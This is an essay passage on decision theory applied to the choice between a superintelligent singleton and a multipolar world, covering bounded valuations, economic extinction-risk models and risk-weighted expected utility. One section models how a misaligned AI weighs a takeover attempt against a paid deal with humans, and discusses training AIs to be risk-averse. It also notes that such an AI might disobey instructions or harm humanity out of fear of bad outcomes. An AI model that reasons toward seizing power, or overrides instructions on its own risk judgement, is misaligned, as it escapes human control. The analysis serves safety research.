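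Linear views are also fussy, in that few futures come close to the best possible. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal civilisation that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what is possible. Value also depends on how the galaxies are used, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a few uses of resources to be far better than nearly all the others. Part of their evidence is a survey in which over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about what advanced civilisations could create, but the claim is plausible without it because there are so many possible uses.

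The main objection to linear views is that they favor extreme gambles. On a linear valuation, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that a linear valuation only ranks outcomes and prospects by how good they are, so a person could accept the ranking and still think it wrong to impose such a gamble on everyone else.

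### What a ceiling applies to

People often put a ceiling on value because they are uncomfortable with gambles of this kind. The ceiling's effect depends heavily on what it applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, it may make no practical difference. The universe is probably enormous and home to many other civilisations, so humanity can move the total only a short distance along the curve, and a short enough stretch of most curves is almost straight.

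For example, under the bounded valuation x/(x + 30), the multipolar world is the better choice if humanity is alone. If other civilisations already have a million units, 100 more units add almost exactly 3.33 times as much value as 30 more, as they would if value were linear, so the singleton is better. About 85 units elsewhere are enough to make the singleton the better choice.

This argument fails for some curves. If value is 1 − e^(−x/30), a million units elsewhere make everything humanity might do less important, but they reduce the value added by 30 units and by 100 units by the same factor, so the multipolar world is still better however many units exist elsewhere. The argument therefore works only for curves that straighten as the total grows, or that have a ceiling so high that humanity's contribution is small by comparison.

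Alternatively, the ceiling might apply only to the difference that humanity makes. Value elsewhere in the universe then doesn't count towards the ceiling, so a low ceiling favours the multipolar world again. But such views can prefer a plan that is worse by first-order dominance. Suppose other civilisations will produce either 0 or 40 units, with equal chances. One plan adds 40 units in both cases. Another adds 81 if the others produce nothing and 1 if they produce 40. The second plan dominates, since it gives an even chance of a total of 41 or 81, while the first gives an even chance of 40 or 80. Yet a person who takes the square root of humanity's own contribution scores the first plan at √40 ≈ 6.3 and the second at (√81 + √1)/2 = 5, and so picks the first.

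Moorhouse and MacAskill give little space to valuations like the square root, which are concave but have no ceiling. They think these views combine the faults of both camps by violating separability and still allowing extreme gambles. That is a reason to look for a better view, but many people's moral judgements about scale seem to fit such a curve.

### Good and bad in the same future

A bounded valuation also needs a rule for futures that contain both flourishing and suffering. Joint counting subtracts the bads from the goods and applies the bounded value curve to the balance. Separate counting applies a curve to each and then subtracts. Moorhouse and MacAskill find separate counting more natural.

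Counting goods and bads separately makes a valuation extremely sensitive to bads. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star is already more than halfway to the ceiling, and that bads count as much as goods. A civilisation then spreads to all 10²² stars within reach and devotes one star's worth of its resources, or one part in 10²², to something bad. The same share of the world's present wealth, about $400 trillion, is a few millionths of a cent. One star's worth of bads is enough to take the bads more than halfway to their own limit, so the future achieves less than half of the possible value even if the goods are at the ceiling.

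A smaller version of this effect appears in the standard example. Suppose the valuation is x/(x + 30) and a successful multipolar world contains some bads, perhaps because its powers sometimes carry out threats, while a successful singleton contains none. The singleton becomes the better choice when the multipolar world has about 6 units of bads alongside its 30 good ones under separate counting, or about 14 under joint counting.

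Joint counting is more forgiving but has an odd consequence. If a future contained a million galaxies of suffering and just enough galaxies of flourishing to offset them, it would be no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then turn it into a mostly-great future.

Bads raise a further problem for both methods. If there is a limit to how bad things can be, it could be right to add vast amounts of suffering to a world already near that limit for the sake of a small good. If there is no limit, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of an excellent one, and extinction may look like the safest result. A footnote to Forethought's series gives MacAskill's draft estimate that bads deserve about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods.

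Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a view is easygoing only if it puts a low ceiling on the difference humanity makes and counts goods and bads jointly. They consider that combination narrow and implausible, so they expect the correct view to be fussy. A fussy view doesn't necessarily imply that a singleton is better. A person who counts bads separately may be almost indifferent between 30 units and 100, and will choose whichever world is likely to contain less cruelty.

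### Counting the same caution twice

Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities already include a person's caution, so marking the singleton down again for being risky would count that caution twice.

Suppose a woman judges a sure 30 units to be exactly as good as a 35% chance of 100. On her utility scale, the multipolar world scores 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315 and the singleton scores 0.4. She then takes the square root of every utility to allow for the singleton's risk. Thirty units now score 0.59, so the multipolar world rises to 0.53 and beats the singleton, which stays at 0.4. But on the new scale she would need a 59% chance of 100 units to give up a sure 30, and she said 35% was enough. The adjustment is a mistake if 35% was her considered answer, and if it wasn't, she should correct that answer instead of adjusting the utilities.

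Moorhouse and MacAskill's values leave no risk still to allow for either, because they too come from comparisons between gambles.

Discounting for risk is not double counting if the numbers came from another source, such as a tally of happy lives. The opposite mistake is to attribute every concave curve to a dislike of risk. *What is Risk Aversion?* (2016) retells Bengt Hansson's story of a professional gambler who won't trade his only copy of a favourite book for an even chance of three copies or none. He has no use for more copies, like the coffee drinker who cannot tolerate a second cup.

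The economists Alaoui and Penta (2025) argue in *What's in a u?* that diminishing value and dislike of risk can be separated even within expected utility theory. On their account, a person's attitude to risk depends on both the declining value of money and an independent attitude to "pure risk".

### How much extinction risk would economists accept?

Economists have long used concave utility curves for money. Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) uses them in a simple model to ask how much risk of human extinction is worth taking for the wealth that AI could bring. In the model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual chance of extinction (Jones says he made up the 1%), and society decides how long to run it.

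A person who consumes c has utility ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c if γ is 1. A higher γ makes the utility curve bend more sharply, and ū is a constant that makes being alive better than being dead. Jones sets ū so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, because in American data, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. It is time to stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because ten is the ratio of the 10% growth to the 1% risk.

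With logarithmic utility, that point comes after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is one in three. With γ = 2, it comes after four and a half years, when consumption has grown 57% and the chance of extinction is 4%. With γ = 3, the acceptable risk is only 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is five, already below six, so society should not run the AI at all under any of these utility curves.

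A second model treats AI as a single gamble and compares it with ordinary growth of 2% a year. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth accepting.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

The middle column may look strange at first, but it follows from a low ceiling on utility. With γ = 2, utility can never exceed 7, and an average American's life today is already at 6, so even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better. Longer lives avoid this limit because they add years of utility rather than raising the utility of each year.

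The multipolar world is clearly better on these curves if the two futures differ only in how rich people are. Suppose success makes everyone 100 times richer than today under a singleton and 30 times richer in a multipolar world, and failure means extinction. With logarithmic utility, the singleton scores 0.4 × (6 + log 100) = 4.2 and the multipolar world scores 0.9 × (6 + log 30) = 8.5. So the multipolar world scores twice as high even on the curve that tolerates a one-in-three chance of extinction.

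But that calculation gives all the new resources to a fixed number of people. Jones measures social welfare by adding up everyone's utility, so welfare is concave in each person's consumption but linear in the number of people. If a hundredfold increase in resources supported a hundred times as many people at today's standard of living, welfare would rise a hundredfold, and the singleton would come out ahead, 40 to 27. In one of Jones's examples, doubling everyone's lifespan also doubles the population, so a utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to achieve it.

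Evidence about money cannot settle whether each extra galaxy is worth less than the last. The economist David Friedman explains in *Why Risk Aversion Isn't* that people buy the most important things first, so each further dollar buys something that matters less to them. This does not show how the value of other goods changes as one has more of them.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that people who value their lives as much as Americans seem to would each pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year's income per person. In most versions of his model, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year on making AI safer, even if future generations count for nothing. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) adds that the dangers may arrive before most of the benefits, which is a reason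 not to hurry. Large economic gains have to wait until AI can do nearly every step of a job, but a bad actor can do great damage by using AI to attack a single weak point.

Safety work or waiting might raise the singleton's chance of success above 40%. On the square-root valuation, the singleton would be better than the multipolar world if that chance reached just over 49%. Someone who rejects a singleton today because additional resources add less and less value might therefore accept a safer one later.

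### How an AI would weigh a deal against a takeover

An AI that considers seizing power faces a similar choice. A takeover attempt is a gamble on controlling everything, while cooperating with humans brings a modest reward. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosopher Elliott Thornley and MacAskill propose training AIs to value extra resources less the more they have, so that a misaligned AI would rather accept payment than rebel.

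A misaligned AI that values resources linearly and has a 50% chance of taking over would want more than half the universe in exchange for cooperating. That is a lot to give up, those resources might help the AI seize the rest later, and the AI might not believe the offer.

Mild concavity wouldn't be nearly enough to make an AI satisfied with a small share of resources. A square-root valuation changes the verdict in the standard example, but an AI with that valuation would still want a quarter of the universe, even if it trusted the offer completely. If it thought there was only a 51% chance that humans would keep their word, it would want 96%.

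Thornley and MacAskill therefore recommend a curve that levels off at very low wealth, 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. An attempt with a 50% chance of seizing the universe is then worth about 0.5. A 51% chance of receiving x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which passes 0.5 when x is about $394. Paid as a steady income, that is roughly ten cents a day. If the AI were 90% sure of being paid, $82 would be enough. If the 0.01 in the formula were 10,000 times smaller, the AI would want about $3.94 million, which is still affordable if it does valuable work.

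Another advantage of these exponential curves is that the AI's choices don't depend on how rich it already is, for the same reason that distant civilisations didn't affect the exponential valuation earlier. Trainers therefore don't need to know what other resources the AI expects to have.

The method works only if the AI thinks payment for cooperating is more likely than success in rebelling, so it offers little protection against an AI that is almost certain to win. Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because the AI would rather steal $10 with near certainty than earn $394 with a 51% chance. And an AI that was risk-averse about human welfare might fear a terrible future so much that it disobeyed reasonable instructions, or even tried to drive humanity extinct to prevent something worse. Humans face the same danger if they treat the value of good outcomes as limited but the harm of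 bad ones as unlimited.

Risk aversion trained with small sums also may not carry over to a real chance of taking over the world. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports instilling risk aversion that extended to situations unlike the training examples, in models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. Those models are small, and none had a real opportunity to seize power. In an EA Forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a reader doubted that current techniques could make a superintelligence risk-averse. The reply was that success is uncertain but likely enough to justify trying.

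Thornley and MacAskill don't recommend these preferences to humans, since they think it unwise to choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the universe. But the preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so an AI could hold them and still be consistent. If the training worked, several AIs might share power for a long time without any of them gambling on sole control, which would make a multipolar world more stable.

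### When one is unsure which valuation is right

Many people will find both linear and concave valuations somewhat plausible. A natural way to combine them is to average them, weighted by one's credence in each (how likely one thinks it is to be correct), but this requires a common scale, which the valuations don't come with. Multiplying all of one valuation's numbers by ten doesn't change its ranking of prospects, but gives it ten times the influence on the average.

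Suppose the two candidates are the linear and square-root valuations, and both are scaled so that extinction is worth 0 and the best outcome, 100 units, is worth 1. Then 30 units are worth 0.30 on the linear view and 0.55 on the square-root view. The singleton wins if the credence-weighted average of these values is below four-ninths, which requires a credence in linearity above 42%. If instead the two views agree on the value of 30 units, set at 1, then 100 units are worth 3.33 on the linear view and 1.83 on the square-root view, and the singleton wins if credence in linearity exceeds 28%.

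| Amount that both views value equally | Credence in linearity above which the singleton wins |
|---|---|
| 100 units | 42% |
| 30 units | 28% |
| 1 unit | 7% |
| One galaxy | 0.0005% |

The smaller the amount of resources to which both views assign the same value, the more the linear view dominates, because the value it assigns grows much faster beyond that amount. If both views agree on the value of a single flourishing galaxy, even a tiny credence in the linear view is enough to favor the singleton.

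Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that setting the best outcome at 1 on every view is not fair, even though it gives each view the same range. It is absurd for news about distant galaxies to change how much the linear view counts in choices about things of a known size, such as saving a city, but under this scaling it would. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using this scaling would have had to fit the linear view's much larger range back into the interval from 0 to 1, and the linear view would have lost all but a billionth of its weight in those choices.

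Another method, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible, scales the views so that their values vary equally across possible outcomes. The threshold is then 47% if outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 100 units, and lower if poor outcomes are much more common than good ones. So this method also requires assumptions about which outcomes to include and how often each occurs. Every scaling assumes that some difference matters equally on both views, and neither view contains the information needed to check that assumption.

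This choice matters more when some futures are worse than extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who gives equal credence to three utilitarian views: one with no limits on value, one with a ceiling and a floor, and one with only a ceiling. A cautious option has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. A bold option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future.

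If extinction is 0 and the best future is 1 on every view, the worst future is −1 on the first two views and −10,000 on the third. The cautious option then scores about 0.5 and the bold one about −333. But on both the first and third views, the badness of suffering grows in step with its amount, so perhaps the worst future should be equally bad on both. If we multiply the first view's numbers by 10,000 to make it so, the cautious option scores about 167 and the bold one about 1,667.

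Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude from this that, where every option is better than extinction, views without a ceiling should have more influence than the simple scaling gives them. The standard example meets that condition, and so would favour the singleton, only because it leaves out the possibility that the singleton is cruel.

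## Giving extra weight to bad outcomes, and choosing for other people

A person can value every unit of resources equally and still refuse the singleton's gamble. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates this with Sheila, a birdwatcher choosing between two nature reserves. Each new species gives her as much pleasure as the last. At the first reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At the second she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none, depending on whether the migration has started. The second averages 50 species, so someone who maximises expected utility would choose it. But it also seems sensible for Sheila to choose the first, because she doesn't want to risk seeing none.

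### How risk-weighted expected utility works

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows for Sheila's choice. Like expected utility, it uses the values of the outcomes and their probabilities, but it adds a function R that represents the chooser's attitude to risk. R turns each probability into a weight. It leaves 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, and it rises as the probability rises. The calculation has four steps:

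1. Put the outcomes in order from worst to best.
2. Start with the value of the worst outcome, because the chooser is certain to get at least that.
3. For each better outcome, take its gain over the outcome just below it, and multiply that gain by R(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well.
4. Add everything up.

For three outcomes worth u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, the score is u₁ + R(p₂ + p₃)(u₂ − u₁) + R(p₃)(u₃ − u₂).

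If R(p) = p, the score is the ordinary expected value. If R(p) = pᵏ with k above 1, gains that come only in the luckier cases get less weight than their probability, and the chooser is risk-averse. Sheila's uncertain trip scores 100 × R(½), so she prefers the sure 49 species whenever R(½) is below 0.49, which is true for any k above 1.03.

In the standard example, the worst outcome of both futures is 0 units, so the singleton scores 100 × 0.4ᵏ and the multipolar world scores 30 × 0.9ᵏ. The multipolar world scores higher when k exceeds 1.48.

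| k | Sure amount as good as an even chance of 100 or 0 | Singleton | Multipolar world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 27 |
| 1.48 | 36 | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| 2 | 25 | 16 | 24.3 |
| 2.6 | 16 | 9.2 | 22.8 |

When k is 2, the score is the average result of running the gamble twice and keeping the worse outcome. The singleton gives 100 units both times with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so its score is 16 units.

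Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that two people can agree about every value and every probability and still reasonably disagree about what to do. One may care more about making sure that things don't go too badly, and the other about keeping a chance that they go extremely well. She knows of no argument that either goal should come first, but she does set limits. If a successful career in music is worth ten times as much to someone as a successful career in law, it would be unreasonable to choose law when music has a 98% chance of success, or music when its chance is 0.1%. Buchak tentatively guesses that a reasonable person can care up to about five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half. On the pᵏ curve, that limit corresponds to a k of about 2.6, so reasonable attitudes include values of k on both sides of 1.48.

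The rule also fits the usual choices in Allais's problem. A person who values every dollar equally and has a k of 1.2 scores the gamble in the first problem at about $2,398, so she takes the certain $2,400. In the second problem, she scores the 33% chance of $2,500 at $661 and the 34% chance of $2,400 at $658, so she chooses the larger prize.

### When the two kinds of caution come apart

For any gamble between a prize and nothing, a valuation of xᵃ and a risk function of pᵏ give the same certainty equivalent if k = 1/a. This is why the scores at k = 2 equal the certainty equivalents under the square-root valuation. If a person chose only among such gambles, an observer could not tell from her choices whether she valued later units less or gave extra weight to failure.

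The square-root valuation and the k = 2 weighting can disagree when there is a third possible outcome. Suppose that a bad singleton often leaves humanity a small share of the resources, so that the singleton now offers a 40% chance of 100 units, a 40% chance of 10 and a 20% chance of 0. On the square-root valuation it scores 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 3.16 = 5.3, which is above the multipolar world's 4.9. With k = 2 and linear value, it scores 0.8² × 10 + 0.4² × 90 = 20.8, which is still below the multipolar world's 24.3. The results differ because 10 units are worth about a third as much as 100 on the square-root valuation, but only a tenth as much on the linear one.

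A guarantee that humanity would keep a modest reserve might therefore persuade the first cautious person to accept a singleton, while the second would want a better chance of full success. With k = 2, the singleton in the original example again needs a success rate of just over 49%, and with k = 2.6 it needs about 57%.

### An argument for hastening extinction

Pettigrew uses Buchak's rule to reach a much more disturbing result. He imagines a philanthropist who can leave things as they are, give to a Happy Future Fund that reduces the risk of extinction, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works for a peaceful, painless end to humanity. His model has four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of human life lived with constant, extraordinary pleasure.

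| Future | Value | Probability if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: 10 billion people at a time for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling: long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable: the same numbers, in unremitting suffering | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donation to the Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and raises the other three probabilities in proportion. A donation to the Quiet End Foundation does the reverse. Since the long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the long miserable one, the Happy Future Fund has the highest expected value. A donation to it adds about a billion excellent years of life on average, while saving a hundred young children for certain would add about 7,000 ordinary ones.

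Pettigrew finds that when k is above 1.5, the order reverses, with the Quiet End Foundation first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last. Preventing extinction makes the best and worst futures more likely by the same small proportion. Roughly, this is an improvement if the best future's transformed probability, (1/100,000)ᵏ, is greater than the worst future's 1 in 10 million. The two are equal at k = 1.4, and allowing for the middling future moves the turning point to about 1.41.

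That is below 1.48, so on this family of curves, anyone cautious enough to reject the singleton in the standard example is also cautious enough to prefer the end of humanity in Pettigrew's model. People who recommend a multipolar world because they give extra weight to disaster need to explain why the same weight does not count against every long future that might turn out terribly.

Pettigrew checks whether the result depends on his numbers. When k is 1.5 or more, it holds for any probability of extinction, and even if the donation's effect is a hundred times weaker or a thousand times stronger. Counting the value of art, science and other achievements can reverse it, but when k = 1.5 they must make the long happy future more than 2.5 times as good, and when k = 1.6 even eight times is not enough. The result is less secure if both charities also improve the odds that any surviving future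 is a good one, and with k = 1.5 the Happy Future Fund soon comes out ahead.

The assumption that the long happy future is extremely unlikely matters more than these checks suggest. Raising a probability to the power 1.5 cuts 1 in 100,000 by a factor of more than 300, to about 1 in 32 million, but cuts 40% only to 25%. If the long happy future had a 40% chance and the long miserable one 0.4%, which keeps Pettigrew's ratio, hastening extinction would rank first only if k exceeded about 6, a level of caution Buchak would consider unreasonable.

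The standard example is less alarming because its odds are much better. Suppose the whole 10% chance of failure in the multipolar world meant a future worth −100 units. With k = 2, the multipolar world would still score 5.3, which is better than extinction. The singleton is more vulnerable. A person with k = 2 would prefer extinction to the singleton if just over 8 percentage points of its 60% chance of failure meant such a future and the rest meant 0 units. A risk-neutral person would accept up to 40 percentage points.

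Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reject the practical conclusion even for people who are very risk-averse. If the aim is to make a miserable future less likely, it is always better to move that probability to a happy future than to extinction, and working against permanent totalitarianism or factory farming might do so. They also doubt that humanity could end quietly. Voluntary extinction would need every person on Earth to take part, with no accidents. The remaining methods, such as weapons for a great-power war or a reckless rush to advanced AI, would make a miserable future more likely. These objections apply to policies for ending humanity, and leave open whether a cautious person should be glad or sorry that humanity will probably survive.

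Pettigrew doesn't recommend funding extinction either. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the longtermist account of value or with consequentialism, the view that only the goodness of outcomes matters morally. He says he doesn't know what to conclude himself.

### Plans that people would not keep

Others blame the decision rule. Risk-weighted expected utility violates independence, the axiom that a choice between two prospects should not depend on what they have in common. As a result, someone who follows the rule may make a plan and later want to abandon it.

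Suppose there is a 50% chance that superintelligence proves impossible and the world settles at 30 units. If it proves possible, leaders can hold back, which also gives 30 units, or build a singleton with a 60% chance of 100 units and a 40% chance of 0. A woman with k = 2 must choose which policy to support in advance. Holding back gives 30 units for certain, while a policy of building scores 0.8² × 30 + 0.3² × 70 = 25.5, so she supports a treaty against building. Then superintelligence proves possible. Building now scores 0.6² × 100 = 36, so she wants to break the treaty, even though she had already allowed for this possibility when she supported it. Someone who maximised expected utility with a square-root valuation would prefer building both before and after learning that superintelligence is possible.

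*Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, distinguishes three responses to people who violate independence as Allais's subjects do. Theorists can call these people's preferences irrational, redescribe the outcomes until expected utility theory fits, or give up that theory, as Buchak does. She also holds that people should evaluate whole courses of action instead of each choice on its own. On that view, the woman in the example should compare 30 with 25.5 once and keep to the treaty. But she would then be acting against what she prefers at the moment of choice, and a politician who felt as she did might break the treaty.

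Evaluating whole courses of action also makes risk aversion matter less when risks repeat, because repeated risks tend to cancel out. In one of Buchak's examples, a person chooses between $4 for certain and a coin flip for $10 or nothing. With k = 2, one flip scores only $2.50, but a series of a hundred flips scores about $472, against $400 for taking the $4 every time. Someone who treats a lifetime of small risks as a single gamble will therefore behave much as expected utility theory recommends. The choice between a singleton and a multipolar world happens only once, so its risks can't cancel out in this way. Buchak says that attitudes to risk matter most in such cases.

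Buchak also defends the rule against Pettigrew and another philosopher, Rachael Briggs, who had both argued that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. Pettigrew had added that expected utility theory can represent the preferences that supposedly need a different rule, and Briggs that the new rule deprives people of a useful way to simplify their decisions. Buchak thinks both arguments fail but admits that they reveal some drawbacks.

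One known problem is that a person who follows the rule may turn down free information. Buchak defends this on the grounds that information sometimes misleads, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh offer a case to which that defence doesn't apply. Suppose there are two planets, ours and another, with a 70% chance that both civilisations become utopias worth 100 each and a 30% chance that both become dystopias worth −100 each. With k = 2, this gamble is not worth taking on either planet. Humanity can end itself now, or it can wait and have a 50% chance of developing the means to prevent civilisation on the other planet as well.

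Ending humanity now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, even though waiting might stop a gamble that the chooser thinks nobody should take. Waiting brings a 50% chance of two empty planets, an outcome in the middle of the ranking. That reduces the weight on the other planet's utopia from 0.49 to 0.12, but the weight on its dystopia only from 0.51 to 0.28. Under this rule, gaining a useful ability makes the prospect worse. This is a serious defect in a rule meant to guide choices about powerful technology, although Kowalczyk and Venkatesh do not say that it is decisive.

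### Whose attitude to risk counts?

If reasonable people can differ about risk, whoever builds a superintelligence has to choose an attitude to risk for everyone else. Under Buchak's Risk Principle, when we choose for someone, we should use their own attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise the most cautious reasonable attitude.

Buchak's example is a driver who discovers that the back seatbelts in a carpool are broken. The driver needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to make them late by fixing the belts, even if they would all have preferred to leave on time. Buchak contrasts this with choosing ice cream for a friend, where a slight hint that he likes vanilla is reason enough to buy it. She admits she cannot explain why people may complain about too much risk but not about too much caution. She thinks the principle fits how people already judge such cases.

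Nobody knows how future people will feel about risk, so Buchak concludes that decisions that mainly affect them should be very cautious. In her illustration, heavy industry carries a 5% chance of a climate disaster worth −10,000 to future people and is otherwise worth 500. Limiting emissions reduces the chance of disaster to 1% but is otherwise worth 0. Industry has the better average, −25 against −100, but the limits come out ahead for any k above about 1.2. Applied to the standard example, her principle would require a k of about 2.6, and the multipolar world would score higher, 22.8 against 9.2.

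Pettigrew accepts the basic idea but finds the principle too strict. He imagines eight climbers roped together near a summit. If the leader falls on the next stretch, everyone will be badly injured. She can't consult the others, but she knows that they value the summit and fear injury as much as she does. She also knows that five would go on and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, which suggests that cautious people's preferences deserve extra weight, but he doesn't think cautious people deserve a veto. A government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people would find them too risky, and a one-in-a-million chance that someone would object shouldn't determine what we do for them.

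He also limits the principle to choices that could harm somebody. For example, if one holiday destination is sure to be very good and another might be either good or wonderful, a traveller may pick the second for a cautious companion. Where different choices or events would lead to different populations, he suggests working out an attitude to risk for each possible population and then combining them, again giving extra weight to caution.

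One way to combine people's attitudes to risk is to take a weighted average of their R functions. Suppose some people are risk-neutral and the rest have k = 2. If the two groups have equal weight, the singleton scores 28 and the multipolar world 25.7. The multipolar world wins only if the cautious group has more than 61% of the weight. If three people in eight are cautious, as on Pettigrew's mountain, each would have to count about 2.6 times as much as a risk-neutral person for the multipolar world to win. Extra weight for caution may therefore change the choice, but Pettigrew doesn't specify how much is fair.

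Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that other people's attitudes to risk should count at all. If such an attitude is only a personal view about how to pursue one's goals, someone who wants to serve another person's interests has little reason to adopt it, except perhaps as a legal proxy or an elected representative. The climbers' leader should turn back simply because we shouldn't impose a serious risk of harm on people who haven't agreed to it. This explanation also covers cases that Pettigrew's handles badly. For example, a surgeon may perform a risky operation with a patient's consent, without first finding out how cautious the patient is.

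Their explanation may count more strongly against the singleton than Pettigrew's does. Most people alive have not agreed to the singleton's 60% chance of failure, and averaging their attitudes to risk is not the same as getting their consent. But they haven't agreed to the multipolar world's 10% chance either, so a strict rule against imposing serious risks would forbid both. The exception for representatives also gives an elected government a reason to consult its citizens' attitudes, which a private company may not have.

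A similar question already arises for AI agents that act for their users. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models. In one, the agent is a proxy that should copy its user's attitude to risk. In the other, it is a tool whose attitude the developer sets or restricts. A superintelligence that acted for everyone could not be a proxy in any simple sense, because its users would disagree about how much risk to take.

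### People who may never exist

Almost everyone who would live under a singleton or in a multipolar world is not yet born, and the choice between the two will affect who is born. The philosopher Derek Parfit called attention to the difficulty this raises, known as the non-identity problem. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh extend it to attitudes to risk.

In their example, a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties or wait and have a different child in her stable thirties. The first child would be equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, and would grow up cautious. The second would be certain to be moderately content, and would grow up loving risk. Either way, her child's attitude to risk will imply that she chose wrongly, since a cautious person would have waited and a risk-lover would not. The founders of a singleton could be in the same position if it gave people security and taught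 them to value it so much that they would never have taken the gamble that created it.

The alternative of judging each option only by the risk attitudes of the people it would create leads to a different absurdity. Suppose two neighbourhoods offer a child the same odds of happiness, but one is slightly less pleasant and its children grow up bolder about risk. Parents would have to choose the less pleasant one because people raised there mind the odds less. A government could likewise justify a reckless policy by raising a generation that enjoyed recklessness.

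Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, finds a deeper problem in how Pettigrew aggregates across people. One method adds up everyone's welfare in each outcome, then applies a shared attitude to risk to the totals. Another evaluates the gamble for each person using that person's own attitude to risk, then adds up the results. For a fixed population, the two methods give the same answer under expected utility with shared probabilities, but they can give different answers under Buchak's rule.

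Mogensen's example is a lottery with 100 tickets and two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both make the usual choices in Allais's problem.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble E: Afryea | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Gamble E: Beom-seok | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble F: Afryea | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble F: Beom-seok | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

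Both people prefer F. Afryea likes its certainty, and Beom-seok, who will probably get nothing either way, likes its larger prize. But on every ticket the two gambles pay the same two sums and differ at most in who gets which. Anyone who cares only about how good the outcomes are must therefore be indifferent between them, even though anyone who respects these two people's attitudes to risk should choose F. Mogensen concludes that respect for attitudes to risk belongs to a morality of what we owe to individuals, and cannot simply be added to the utilitarian reasoning that Pettigrew's argument is about.

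In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Pettigrew answers that only the choice of R has to be justified to the people affected, because morality already determines what counts as good. He adds that even if everyone had the same attitude to risk, utilitarians would face a similar difficulty if rational people can assign different probabilities to the same event. Mogensen replies that Afryea and Beom-seok would hardly be satisfied to hear that someone had used their R to choose the gamble neither of them wanted.

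The method that does respect individuals' attitudes to risk fails to give sensible results when people might not exist. A gamble in which Csaba is never born in some outcomes has no definite value for him, because he has no level of welfare in those outcomes, not even zero. Mogensen considers assessing people's prospects on the assumption that they exist and then weighing the possible populations by Buchak's rule. In his test case, adding a person with a life worth living to one outcome of a gamble lowers its score from 6.67 to 4.56. He knows of no method that respects individuals' attitudes to risk and also gives sensible results when the population can vary. If he is right, Buchak's case for caution on behalf of distant generations fails, although there may be other reasons for such caution.

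### What the public thinks of the gamble

Mogensen's objection does not apply to people alive today, because they will have existed whichever future comes about. We can also ask them about their attitudes to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues report strong evidence from experiments and economic behaviour that most people are at least somewhat risk-averse in most situations. It is less clear whether that caution extends to superintelligence.

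*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters, taken between May 29 and June 3, 2026. About 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, reports that Americans surveyed saw promise in AI generally, but were wary of unchecked progress towards systems that match or exceed the best human experts and wanted strong independent oversight. The institute campaigns for limits on such systems.

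These answers show how dangerous people think AI is and what they want governments to do about it, but not how much danger they would accept in return for the benefits. A voter who expects extinction might still support the gamble if she thought the alternatives were just as bad, and one who put the danger at 1% might find even that too high.

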